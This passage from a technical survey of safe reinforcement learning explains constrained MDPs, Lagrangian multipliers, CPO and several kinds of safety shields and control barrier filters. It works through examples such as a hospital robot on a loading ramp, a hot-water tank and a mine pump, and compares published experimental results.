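A multiplier of 10 does not identify the best policy in the example, but it can be used to find how much that policy earns. For each λ, the highest reward the agent can reach after subtracting λ(cost − d) is 20 − 0.9λ for multipliers up to 10, and 10 + 0.1λ above that. The minimum over all λ is 11, at λ = 10, which equals what the one-in-ten policy earns. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best achievable reward rises with the budget, so raising the budget by 0.01 raises that reward by 0.1.

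In many optimization problems, the lowest point on such a curve lies above the true optimum, and the difference is called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that constrained MDPs have no gap if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition).

The proof relies on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For any two policies, and any mixture of their frequencies, some policy has exactly those mixed frequencies. Since reward and cost are weighted sums of the frequencies, this policy's reward and cost are the same mixture of the two policies' rewards and costs.

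Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not provide a way to find the best policy. Calculating even one point on the curve requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, which may be intractable. Using a neural network that can only approximate some policies also brings back a gap, which shrinks as the approximation error shrinks. In the researchers' grid world, an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. It learned to use the safe bridge, but agents whose policies grouped too many squares together failed to learn a successful route.

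The result also assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a duality gap appears when those probabilities can lie anywhere within a range.

### Averages, trajectories and single steps

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety constraint. The constraints differ mainly in whether they limit an average, the chance of a violation, the total over one trajectory (a single run from start to finish), or what happens at each step. Suppose the agent in the example makes ten choices a day and takes the risky action each time with probability 0.1.

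| What the constraint limits | Example | Does the one-in-ten policy comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | One risky action a day on average | Yes |
| Chance of any violation | A 10 percent chance per day of taking the risky action at all | No, the chance is about 65 percent |
| Total cost of each trajectory | Never more than one risky action in a day | No, about 26 percent of days have two or more |
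| Cost in every state | No risky action at any step | No |

The agent can meet the limit on each day's total without losing any reward if it counts its risky actions. It takes the risky action exactly once a day and earns 110, as much as the random policy earns on average. Wachi and colleagues describe a general version of this method, which adds the remaining budget to the agent's state and forbids the agent to exceed it. This is harder when an action's cost is random, because the agent has to avoid every action whose cost might exceed the remaining budget.

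Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limiting an average is not equivalent to limiting a probability. An average of 0.1 scrapes a day can mean one scrape on one day in ten, or ten scrapes on one day in a hundred.

A low enough average number of violations guarantees a low chance of any violation, because the probability of at least one can't exceed the expected number. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) therefore replaces a limit on probability with a tighter limit on average cost. This makes the policy too cautious when violations come in clusters.

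### Constrained Policy Optimization

The Lagrangian method aims to satisfy the constraint by the end of training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed so that every policy during training satisfies it too, at least approximately. CPO estimates from recent experience how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest estimated reward among those that keep the estimated cost within budget and the new policy close to the old one. CPO recalculates its multiplier for each update, so it doesn't have to wait for the multiplier to increase gradually.

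If the algorithm solved each update exactly, the cost of the new policy would be at most

d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

Here δ limits how far the action probabilities may move in one update, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from following the new policy instead of the old one for one step. This bound can be loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows the agent to exceed its budget by about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound doesn't restrict it any further.

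CPO did much better in experiments than its bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues rewarded simulated robots for running in a wide circle but assigned a cost for leaving a narrower safe area. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all their environments. The Lagrangian method usually ended training within the limit, but a four-legged robot's costs jumped midway through, when it learned to run and the multiplier couldn't increase fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe but substantially reduced its reward. For the four-legged robot, a fixed penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and a penalty of 5 kept it from ever learning to earn any reward.

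CPO still limits only average cost, and it relies on estimates. If a bad update puts the policy too far over budget, CPO takes a recovery step solely to lower the cost, but by then the violation has already happened. Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical safety guarantee for CPO during or after training.

Mestres and colleagues prove a stronger result for their own method, which also handles limits on probability. With high probability, violations throughout training stay below a bound that depends on the bias of the estimates and shrinks as the agent collects more test runs for each update. But for a policy with 10,000 weights, gradient estimates between −1 and 1, an error tolerance of 0.1 and a failure chance of 1 in 1,000 per update, the theorem requires about 35 million runs per update. Over 100 updates, the allowed chance of failure adds up to 10 percent. The researchers used the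 method to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that this training did not meet all the theorem's assumptions.

### Why learned policies miss a budget of zero

If costs are never negative, a budget of zero does forbid the risky action. The average of such costs can be zero only if the agent incurs no cost at all, except in events of probability zero. The distinctions in the table then disappear, because one risky action breaks every kind of limit. (If the designer also gave credits for careful driving, they could cancel out a crash.)

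However, a softmax policy can't meet this limit in the example, because training only pushes the risky action's probability p toward zero without reaching it. The push is proportional to p(1 − p), so progress slows as p approaches zero. At p = 0.001, the push is about 250 times weaker than at p = 0.5.

The multiplier also causes a problem. Cost can't be below zero, so the multiplier never falls, and it keeps rising as long as the agent occasionally takes the risky action. It may eventually become an enormous penalty, with the side effects on learning that such penalties have. The zero-gap theorem doesn't apply either, because no policy can have a cost below zero, so none can be strictly under the limit. A finite multiplier may still be enough, as in the example, where any multiplier above 10 makes the safe action better.

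Rare harms are even harder to limit, because the algorithm has to estimate the cost from experience. When a batch of trips contains no injuries, the measured cost is zero and the multiplier doesn't change.

### Removing actions when the limit is zero

*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) handles a limit of zero by restricting the agent's actions. Each rule is a set of forbidden sequences. For example, a rule against dithering forbids the sequence left, right, left, right. A finite automaton, a simple program that moves between a fixed set of states, tracks how much of a forbidden sequence the agent has completed.

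When the limit is above zero, completing a forbidden sequence adds to the agent's cost, and training penalizes it. When the limit is zero, the researchers call the rule a hard constraint. Before the agent acts, the program uses the automaton to check whether the agent's preferred action would complete a forbidden sequence. If it would, the program tries the agent's next choices in order until it finds a permitted one.

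In three Atari games, agents never broke a rule while this check was running, even if they had trained without it. The check sometimes lowered their scores. In Breakout, the average fell from 272 to 218 under a rule that kept the paddle near the ball.

Quint and colleagues also trained agents with the check and then switched it off. Another of their rules forbade moving in the same direction four times in a row. In Space Invaders, the agents trained with the check broke this rule 14.6 times per 100 steps, compared with 10.9 for agents trained without any constraint. In Seaquest the figures were 8.3 and 9.7. But in Breakout they were 0.09 and 13.6, so those agents mostly followed the rule without the check. Training under a hard constraint evidently doesn't reliably teach an agent to respect it.

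The method also requires that a permitted action always be available. This is easy to arrange for rules about the agent's own moves, since it can always press a different button. It is harder for a rule against collisions, because a robot already sliding toward a wall may have no action that would keep it from hitting the wall. To stop the robot in time, the program would need a model of how it moves.

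### Between a penalty and a prohibition

A constrained MDP excludes policies instead of actions, so it holds up better than a fixed penalty when rewards change. If the risky action's reward rises from 20 to 25, a fixed penalty of 11 no longer deters the agent once it is retrained. Under the constraint, training settles around a multiplier of 15 instead of 10, and the agent still takes the risky action only one time in ten.

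If the risky action becomes twice as harmful after training, the policy still takes it one time in ten, so its average cost is twice the limit. In most of these methods, the multiplier has an effect only during training. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, also note that an optimal policy for a constrained MDP trades off safety against performance, and that this approach does not guarantee safety during learning.

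A constrained MDP with a budget above zero is closer to a penalty, because it allows the unsafe action and limits only how often the agent takes it. With a budget of zero and no negative costs, it is a prohibition, but a multiplier enforces it only with a growing penalty. Quint and colleagues' agents never violated the prohibition because a program outside the policy blocked the forbidden actions.

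## Shields: blocking unsafe actions before they are taken

Quint and colleagues' check looked only one action ahead, which is too late for a robot already sliding toward a wall. A shield is a component outside the policy that looks further ahead. It checks each proposed action against a model of the environment and blocks or replaces any action after which an accident might become unavoidable.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield automatically from a written rule and a rough model of the environment. The method works before training and needs no information about the agent's rewards or neural network.

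### From a written rule to a list of safe actions

In one example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a hot-water tank, trying to use as little energy as possible. The 100-liter tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

The designer first writes these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every moment from now on", and X means "at the next moment", here one second later. G(level < 100) means that the water never reaches 100 liters. The rule for closing the valve is

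G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed a second from now, it must still be closed two and three seconds from now.

The method accepts only safety rules, meaning rules whose violations always show up after a finite time. "The robot never enters the theater" is a safety rule, because one entry breaks it. "The robot eventually delivers every parcel" is not, because an undelivered parcel may still arrive later.

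Next, the designer describes how the environment might behave. The tank loses between 0 and 1 liter per second, and gains between 1 and 2 when the valve is open. This description, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction, has to include every way the real tank can behave. It may also include behavior that never occurs in the real tank, but then the shield may block some actions unnecessarily. It can leave out how energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn for itself.

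An algorithm then treats the rules and the model as a game. The environment picks any water level that the model allows, the agent picks a valve setting, and the agent loses if it ever breaks a rule. The algorithm finds the winning region, which is the set of states from which the agent can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every state the action could lead to is in that region.

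The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because the valve then has to stay open for three seconds, in which 6 liters may flow in and none out. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 liters, because 3 liters may drain away before a closed valve can open again. A check that covered only the next second would let the agent open the valve at 97 liters, since the level could reach at most 99 in that time. But the valve would have to stay open for two more seconds, and the tank could overflow.

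### A dead end that a one-step check misses

The hospital robot is an example small enough to solve by hand. Suppose it can be in four states: at its dock, in the corridor, on a loading ramp where couriers leave parcels, or over the edge of the ramp. Only the last is unsafe. The robot's brakes don't hold on the ramp, so it has to drive forward or backward there.

| State | Command | Where the robot may end up |
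|---|---|---|
| Dock | Wait | Dock |
| Dock | Leave | Corridor |
| Corridor | Return | Dock |
| Corridor | Enter the ramp | Ramp |
| Ramp | Drive forward | Over the edge |
| Ramp | Reverse | Corridor if the ramp is dry, over the edge if it is wet |

A one-step check blocks any command that could immediately send the robot over the edge. In the corridor, it permits "enter the ramp" because the ramp is safe. Once the robot is on the ramp, both available commands could send it over the edge, so the check blocks both, but the robot can't stay where it is.

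To compute the shield, start with the set of safe states, W₀, which contains the dock, the corridor and the ramp. Then apply the same test repeatedly:

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ with at least one command whose possible outcomes all lie in Wₖ.

The ramp fails the test because driving forward ends in a fall and reversing might too. So W₁ contains only the dock and the corridor. The robot can wait at the dock and can return there from the corridor, so both states pass the next round and the set stops shrinking. These two states are the winning region, and the shield blocks "enter the ramp" while the robot still has another choice.

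### What the theorem guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule, during training or afterward, and that the shield always leaves it at least one action. They assume the environment never does anything the model excludes. The agent must also start in the winning region, and the shield must correctly observe the parts of the state that the rule depends on.

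Every state in the winning region has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in the region, and the shield permits only such actions, so the agent never leaves. This proof doesn't depend on the policy, so the guarantee still holds when the network's weights or the rewards change. It holds for an untrained network, and it would hold if the hospital offered a million points for every parcel on the ramp. It doesn't cover an environment that the model fails to describe.

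They also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to. For every blocked action, there is an environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far in which taking that action creates a risk of breaking the rule, whatever the agent does later. A more permissive shield would need a more detailed model. For example, the shield could let the robot use the ramp on dry days if it had a moisture sensor.

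A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions. This list is much like the masks in Huang and Ontañón's games, but it also takes later consequences into account. If the shield acts after, it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, which also works for a finished policy that was never designed for a shield. When the shield replaces an action during training, the designer can penalize the agent for proposing it or give the agent the reward that the replacement earned. Neither option guarantees that the agent will stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

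### Allowing a small risk

This kind of shield ignores probabilities. It closes the ramp even if the floor is wet on only one visit in a hundred, and a hospital that needs the parcels might accept that risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) replaces the absolute rule with a limit p on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

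For each state, their algorithm first estimates the lowest probability of eventual disaster that any policy could achieve. If the ramp is wet on one visit in a hundred, this minimum is 0 in the dock and the corridor, 0.01 on the ramp and 1 over the edge. If an estimate is too low, the shield could let the agent into a state riskier than its limit allows. The standard method, value iteration, approaches the true values from below, so the researchers use a variant that also provides an upper bound.

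The shield then gives the agent a risk allowance, which starts at p. With each action, the agent chooses the allowance it will have in each possible next state. The average of these allowances, weighted by each state's probability, can't exceed the current allowance, and none can be lower than the minimum for its state.

Suppose the robot starts with an allowance of 0.05. On its first visit to the ramp it falls with probability 0.01, and otherwise returns to the corridor with an allowance of q. The averaging rule requires 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × q ≤ 0.05, so q can be at most 0.0404. After five visits the allowance is down to about 0.001. That is too little for the robot to choose a sixth visit outright, but the shield would still let it make a random choice that sends it to the ramp one time in ten. The chance of falling in five visits is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent.

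Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the limit holds for any policy that chooses its action based on the current state and allowance, no matter how well it is trained. But the limit applies to each episode, so a thousand training episodes with p = 0.05 could still include about fifty falls.

They compared their shield with CPO and with PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the Lagrangian method with PPO, a common learning algorithm. Two of the six test environments were grids where the agent had to get past lava with at most a 1 percent chance of falling in, even though 4 percent of its moves went in a random direction. The safety model for another environment, a Pac-Man game with one ghost, had more than 100,000 states.

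The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in every environment. The other two methods generally learned to respect the constraint but did poorly at the task. The researchers suspected that the limits were too strict for them and raised the limit to 50 percent in a smaller follow-up with three runs per method. In the two simplest environments, CPO then reached the best policy, though much more slowly than the shielded agent, and PPO-Lagrangian still did not. On the lava grids, neither converged within a million steps, while the shielded agent had needed at most about 100,000 in any environment.

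The shield had a large advantage because the researchers gave it the exact probabilities of every move that mattered for safety. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had to discover the lava by falling into it. The experiment is good evidence that designers who have these probabilities should use them, but it doesn't show which method is best without them.

### Shields for continuous motion

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so an algorithm can't list its states without rounding them. Rounding each variable to one of 100 values gives a million states for three variables and 10²⁰ for ten, far too many for the method used for the loading ramp.

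Engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h of the state x that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. In a simple version, the filter permits a command u only if

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

Here f describes how the state changes by itself, g describes the effect of the command, and α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which h changes, so the condition limits how fast the system can approach the edge. Suppose h is the distance to a wall and α is 1 per second. A robot 3 meters away may approach at up to 3 meters per second, and a robot half a meter away at up to half a meter per second. Because the speed limit falls as the robot gets closer, it never hits the wall.

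That works if the robot can change its speed instantly. A robot that moves at 2 meters per second and brakes at 1 meter per second squared needs 2 meters to stop. Half a meter from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer avoid a collision, like the robot on the ramp. A valid barrier function has to exclude such states, for instance by subtracting the stopping distance from the distance to the wall. For a drone with ten state variables and limited motors, finding such a function and proving that it works is usually very hard.

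With a backup controller, the designer doesn't have to write the function down. The designer starts with a small base region where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe, such as a steady hover well below the ceiling. The backup controller steers the system toward that region. At every decision, the filter simulates the backup taking over immediately. If the system would reach the base region within a set time without an accident, its current state is recoverable, and the filter permits only commands that keep it in a recoverable state. The backup's own command always qualifies, so at least one command is always available.

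Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train the backup controller with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the base region quickly and safely. The controller needs no separate proof because the filter simulates it before relying on it. A poor backup controller can recover from fewer states, which makes the filter stricter but no less safe.

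When the policy proposes a forbidden command, the filter substitutes the closest permitted one, a step called projection. In symbols, it chooses the permitted u that minimizes ‖u − π(x)‖², where π(x) is the policy's proposal. If the policy's command is to accelerate but the filter requires braking at 0.4 meters per second squared or harder, the robot brakes at exactly 0.4. For Yun and colleagues' simulated drone, the whole procedure took about 0.6 milliseconds, and the drone needed a new command only every 20 milliseconds.

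### A filter against penalties of 1 and 1,000

Yun and colleagues tested the filter on two tasks in which the highest-earning path broke the safety rule. In one, a vehicle had to follow a path that swerved 2.5 meters to either side of the lane's center, but the rule allowed only 1.8 meters. In the other, a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) had to do a full flip while flying a vertical loop that rose half a meter above the permitted ceiling.

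They compared the filter with penalties of 1 and 1,000 points for every time step outside the safe region, and with CPO and a Lagrangian method, each with a cost budget of zero. They trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy in 1,000 episodes. An episode counted as safe only if the agent never broke the rule. The errors below are typical distances from the desired path, sideways for the vehicle and in all directions for the quadrotor.

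| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian method | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Filter with learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The large penalty was almost as safe as the filter. It had no violations in the lane, and the quadrotor went through the ceiling in only about 10 of 10,000 episodes, by 4 millimeters at most. But it was much more cautious, with roughly twice the filter's error on both tasks. A designer would also have needed testing to learn that a penalty of 1,000 was enough and a penalty of 1 was not. The two methods with a budget of zero broke the rule far more often than the large penalty on both tasks, which fits the trouble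 learned policies have with such budgets. They were also less accurate, except that the Lagrangian method followed the path closely in the lane, where it broke the rule in 70 percent of episodes.

The filter also comes with a theorem that covers every starting state from which the backup can recover, not just those in the test. But the filter needs the exact equations of motion, with no randomness, while the penalty methods learned without those equations. The simulation also followed the equations perfectly, so it did not test the filter against a gust of wind or a worn rotor. Yun and colleagues list uncertain dynamics and tests on real hardware as future work.

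### When the penalty gets the same warning

In those tests, the filter could predict an accident, while the penalized agent could learn only from having one. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) removed much of that difference by basing both a shield and a penalty on the same prediction.

Their agents balanced a pendulum, a pole on a moving cart, and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Each agent chose a command and how long to hold it before deciding again. Longer intervals were better because every decision uses sensors, computing time and bandwidth. Before each action, a simplified linear model predicted the system's tilt at the next decision.

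If the predicted tilt was above a threshold, the shield blocked the agent's action. A backup controller prepared in advance then took over for the shortest allowed interval, and the agent lost 100 points. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. In the comparison method, the agent's action went ahead, and the same prediction triggered only a penalty, which the Lagrangian method adjusted during training.

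| Task | Mean interval with the penalty | Time steps over the tilt threshold with the penalty | Mean interval with the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.304 s | 7.95% | 0.385 s |
| Cart and pole | 0.149 s | 0.00% | 0.308 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.188 s | 35.40% | 0.281 s |

These are averages over three training runs, using the best saved agent from each. By the end of training, the penalized quadrotor was over the threshold 59 percent of the time. The penalized pendulum averaged 43 percent, but this varied enormously between runs. On the cart, the penalty prevented violations, but the agent had to decide about twice as often as with the override.

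Haroon and colleagues list zero violations "by construction" for the override and report that it kept the systems safe in all their evaluations. Their proof shows only that the backup never increases a weighted sum of squared errors in the linear model, which is a weaker guarantee than "by construction" suggests. As they acknowledge, the tilt can still grow briefly while the sum falls, and the real system isn't linear.

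The penalty also matched the shield in a harder test, which used a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a different learning algorithm. The penalized agent had no violations, and its intervals were slightly longer than the shielded agent's, at about 0.31 seconds against 0.30. The override never had to act, which was fortunate because the backup controller didn't pass the researchers' own stability test on this system.

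So a prediction alone doesn't explain the shield's advantage on the three smaller systems. The shield also had a controller that could act on the prediction, while the penalized agent had to learn a response from its losses. This difference may matter less with a better learning algorithm.

### Shields that have to learn what is safe

A designer without a model of the environment can train a network to predict which actions are safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) did this for an agent driving through a simulated city. In half the episodes, pedestrians stood on the shortest route. On one of the two maps, the agent also repeated its previous move 30 percent of the time whatever it chose, roughly as if skidding, so braking next to a pedestrian was often too late.

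The agent chose among four options, each a drive to the next intersection in a given direction. Simple logical rules used sensor readings from the neighboring squares to determine whether a single move was safe. A network called a safety critic learned from these one-step judgments and its own experience to estimate the chance that a whole drive would be safe. For example, if a drive takes ten moves and each is safe with probability 0.99, the whole drive is safe with probability of about 0.90.

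The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the critic's estimate of its safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the policy gives two options equal probability and the critic's estimates are 0.99 and 0.01, the shielded agent picks the dangerous one 1 percent of the time. This is much weaker than blocking the option, and the critic's estimates may be wrong, so the method has no guarantee like the one Alshiekh and colleagues provide.

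It still prevented most violations. On the skidding map, agents with a critic trained in advance had 99 percent fewer violations than agents trained with either a penalty or the Lagrangian method. When the critic learned alongside the policy, the reductions were 79 and 80 percent, respectively. A shield that checked only the next move allowed about four times as many violations as the option shield whose critic learned during training. Agents learned to reach the goal nearly optimally with all these methods.

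On the larger map, the shield with the untrained critic had 83 percent fewer violations than the Lagrangian method. The agents trained with a penalty had few violations there too, but they didn't learn to complete the task.

The penalty and Lagrangian agents chose among the same four options, so the options don't explain the difference. But the shield had correct safety rules and error-free sensors, and the critic trained in advance had a separate phase for collecting data. The critic that learned during training is therefore the fairer comparison.

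### Does blocking actions harm learning?

A shield might make an agent safer but worse at its task. An agent that never makes a serious mistake has no experience of the consequences, and the actions the shield blocks may include those with the highest reward. When the shield replaces an action, the agent might also attribute the result to the wrong action.

Alshiekh and colleagues treat the shield as part of the environment. The agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) in which certain actions are missing or have different effects. Any algorithm that eventually finds the best policy in ordinary MDPs will also find the best policy in this one.

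This requires that the shield replace actions according to a fixed rule and that the agent can observe whatever the shield tracks. In the water tank, whether the shield lets the valve close depends on when the valve last moved. Without that information, the agent could not tell why the same command works at some times and not at others.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (October 2025) proves that the best shielded policy earns as much reward in the long run as the best safe policy, provided that the filter is permissive enough. This is true, for example, of a shield that permits every action that keeps the agent in the winning region. A safe policy, meaning one that is certain never to fail, can't leave that region, because outside it every policy has some risk of failing. The shield therefore never interferes with a safe policy, so the best one earns the same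 reward with or without it. Since every shielded policy is safe, none can earn more than the best safe one.

The comparison is with the best safe policy, which may earn less than the best policy overall. If a trip to the ramp earns 12 points and a trip along the corridor earns 10, the robot earns 2 points less per trip with the shield. But any robot that perfectly obeyed the rule against falling would lose the same 2 points, even without a shield. The result also holds only if the same filter stays on when the agent is in use. It applies to the end of learning, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn as fast with a shield.

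Real filters are most likely to fail the permissiveness condition. A filter that kept the robot at its dock forever would be safe but earn no reward. In Yun and colleagues' quadrotor task, a filter with a hand-designed backup controller was as safe as one with a learned backup, but its error was 1.34 meters instead of 0.59. The learned backup could recover from 84 percent of the test states, compared with 60 percent for the hand-designed one. Another filter, whose barrier function could adjust the drone's thrust but not its rotation, also prevented every violation but had an error of 3.71 meters. The objection is right about filters like these, but the cause is their excessive caution, not filtering itself.

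The evidence on learning speed is mixed. In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. An unshielded simulated car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and improved more quickly. In a grid world with bombs, a large penalty kept the unshielded agent from ever reaching the top score. One reason for the faster learning is that an agent can submit a ranked list of actions and learn about every one the shield rejects in a single step.

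Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found the opposite. Their shielded agent learned slightly more slowly than an agent with no safety limit in most environments. It learned much more slowly on the lava grids, where the unrestricted agent quickly learned to head straight for the goal while the shielded one had to find a safer way around. The shielded agent also had a larger action space, because it had to choose risk allowances as well as moves.

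Using the filter during training can also improve performance. Yun and colleagues took a quadrotor policy trained without any safety rule and added the filter only for the test. The policy never broke the rule, but one trained with the filter on had a position error about 45 percent lower. The policy trained without the filter kept steering toward the top of the loop, and the filter kept changing its commands at the last moment. The policy trained with the filter could learn which permitted commands kept the quadrotor closest to the path.

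## When a shield's model is wrong or the shield is removed

A shield's proof applies to the designer's model, and the real environment may behave differently. Suppose the hospital's engineers put the robot on a safety line, drive it onto the loading ramp 100 times, and see it slide over the edge once. They enter a 1 percent chance of a fall per visit in the model and accept a 5 percent chance per day. The shield with a risk allowance then lets the robot visit the ramp five times a day, as before, at a calculated daily risk of 4.9 percent.

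If the true probability is 5 percent, five visits carry a risk of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. A shield with the right number would have stopped the robot after one visit. The engineers weren't necessarily careless, because at that rate, 100 trials produce one fall or none nearly 4 percent of the time.

A shield that ignores probabilities doesn't make this mistake, because it blocks the ramp in either case. But it fails if the designer leaves a possible outcome out of the model. If the robot in the model always returns safely to the corridor when it reverses, the ramp becomes part of the winning region, and the shield permits any number of visits.

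### Risk per action and risk over a whole run

Even with a perfect model, a shield may limit the risk of each action without limiting the risk of the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines a common design called the δ-shield. It blocks any action that raises the chance of eventual disaster by more than a set factor compared with the safest action available at that moment.

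One of their examples is easy to adapt to the hospital. The robot has to pass three doorways. At each of the first two, it can go slowly at no risk or quickly with a 10 percent chance of a crash, and at the third it has to go quickly. The lowest possible risk is therefore 10 percent. Going quickly at one of the first two doorways raises it to 19 percent, which is less than double. A δ-shield that allows up to double the lowest possible risk permits the quick option both times, and a robot that takes it both times crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent. If the hospital's limit is 20 percent, the two permitted actions together exceed it.

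To prevent this, the shield has to record what the robot did at the first doorway. But Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with just five states in which no shield, even one with memory, can enforce the limit without interfering with any safe policy.

Suppose an elevator takes the robot to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. Each floor has a safe exit and one that always ends in a crash, and the probability of a crash may be at most 50 percent. A policy that takes the bad exit on only one floor is within the limit, but a policy that takes it on both floors always crashes. When the robot arrives on floor 1 and heads for the bad exit, the shield has no way to determine what the policy would have done on floor 2. If it permits the bad exit on both floors, the policy that always crashes gets through. If it blocks the bad exit on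 either floor, it interferes with the policy that takes the bad exit only on that floor, which is within the limit.

The shield with a risk allowance avoids this problem because the agent has to divide its allowance between the two floors before the elevator moves. The shields in Heck and colleagues' framework use only the past and the proposed action, so they have to be built on an assumption about the other floor. Shields that use the worst case stay within the limit, but in the experiments they were as strict as a shield that doesn't use probabilities. Shields that use the best case never interfere with a safe policy but may exceed the limit.

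A more useful method starts with a strict shield and adds choices the agent has tried to make, one at a time. It keeps each addition only if the worst policy the new shield allows is still within the limit. The designer can update the shield while the agent is in use, but only between episodes. If the shield changed during an episode, it could allow the bad exit on whichever floor the robot had reached, and the robot would always crash.

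In a simulated drone delivery task, an agent trained only for reward crashed with probability 0.24, above the limit of 0.2. A version of the δ-shield permitted everything the agent did, so the probability stayed at 0.24. A strict shield reduced it to zero but permitted only 21 percent of the agent's choices. The shield that grew between episodes permitted 54 percent, with a crash probability of 0.16. In a few other cases, the δ-shield happened to stay within the limit and permitted more than the growing shield did. All these shields need the exact transition probabilities, which the hospital's engineers didn't have.

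### Repairs that keep a proof

The engineers could put their uncertainty into the model. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), each probability becomes an interval, and the shield has to keep the risk within the limit for every combination of values in the intervals.

For one fall in 100 visits, a standard statistical formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.03 to 5.4 percent. At the upper end, a single visit would exceed the 5 percent limit, so the shield doesn't let the robot choose the ramp outright. If the engineers had seen 100 falls in 10,000 visits, the interval would be about 0.8 to 1.2 percent. The shield would then permit four visits a day, one fewer than if they knew the probability was exactly 1 percent.

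Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that obeys the shield stays within the limit in the real environment if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. They chose the intervals to contain all the true probabilities at once with 95 percent confidence. No number of samples can prove that an outcome never happens, so the designer has to know which outcomes are possible or assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. The intervals also account only for sampling error. If the hospital switches to a slicker floor polish after the tests, the true probability may move outside its interval, in which case the proof would no longer apply.

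The tests covered two versions each of three environments, including Pac-Man, with from 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields that used the single best estimate of each probability often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate, although their agents often earned high rewards. The robust shields met the required level, and their agents' rewards rose with more samples. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples gave probability intervals so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit. The samples came from a simulator, where accidents do no harm. On a real ramp, collecting 10,000 visits would mean about 100 falls even if only 1 percent of visits ended in one.

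The model may also contain a false assumption, which better estimates can't fix. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because it could ignite the gas. No controller can follow both rules when high water and methane occur together, so the designers assume they never do. If they do occur together, the shield's behavior is undefined.

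When the researchers' system detects a broken assumption, it pauses the agent, and a learning program rewrites the assumption to fit what just happened. Another program checks whether any controller can still satisfy the safety rules. If none can, the learning program also weakens the rules, for example by no longer requiring the pump to run when there is methane. The system then computes a new shield. Georgescu and colleagues report perfect compliance and near-optimal rewards in the mine and in the Atari game Seaquest.

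So the agent is still proven to follow a rule, but the rule may be weaker, and the repair begins only after the assumption has failed. In the mine, a program also chooses between risking a flood and risking an explosion, a choice the operators would probably prefer to make in advance. The repair is written in logic, though, so they can read the new rules and see what changed.

### Repairs that lower the violation rate

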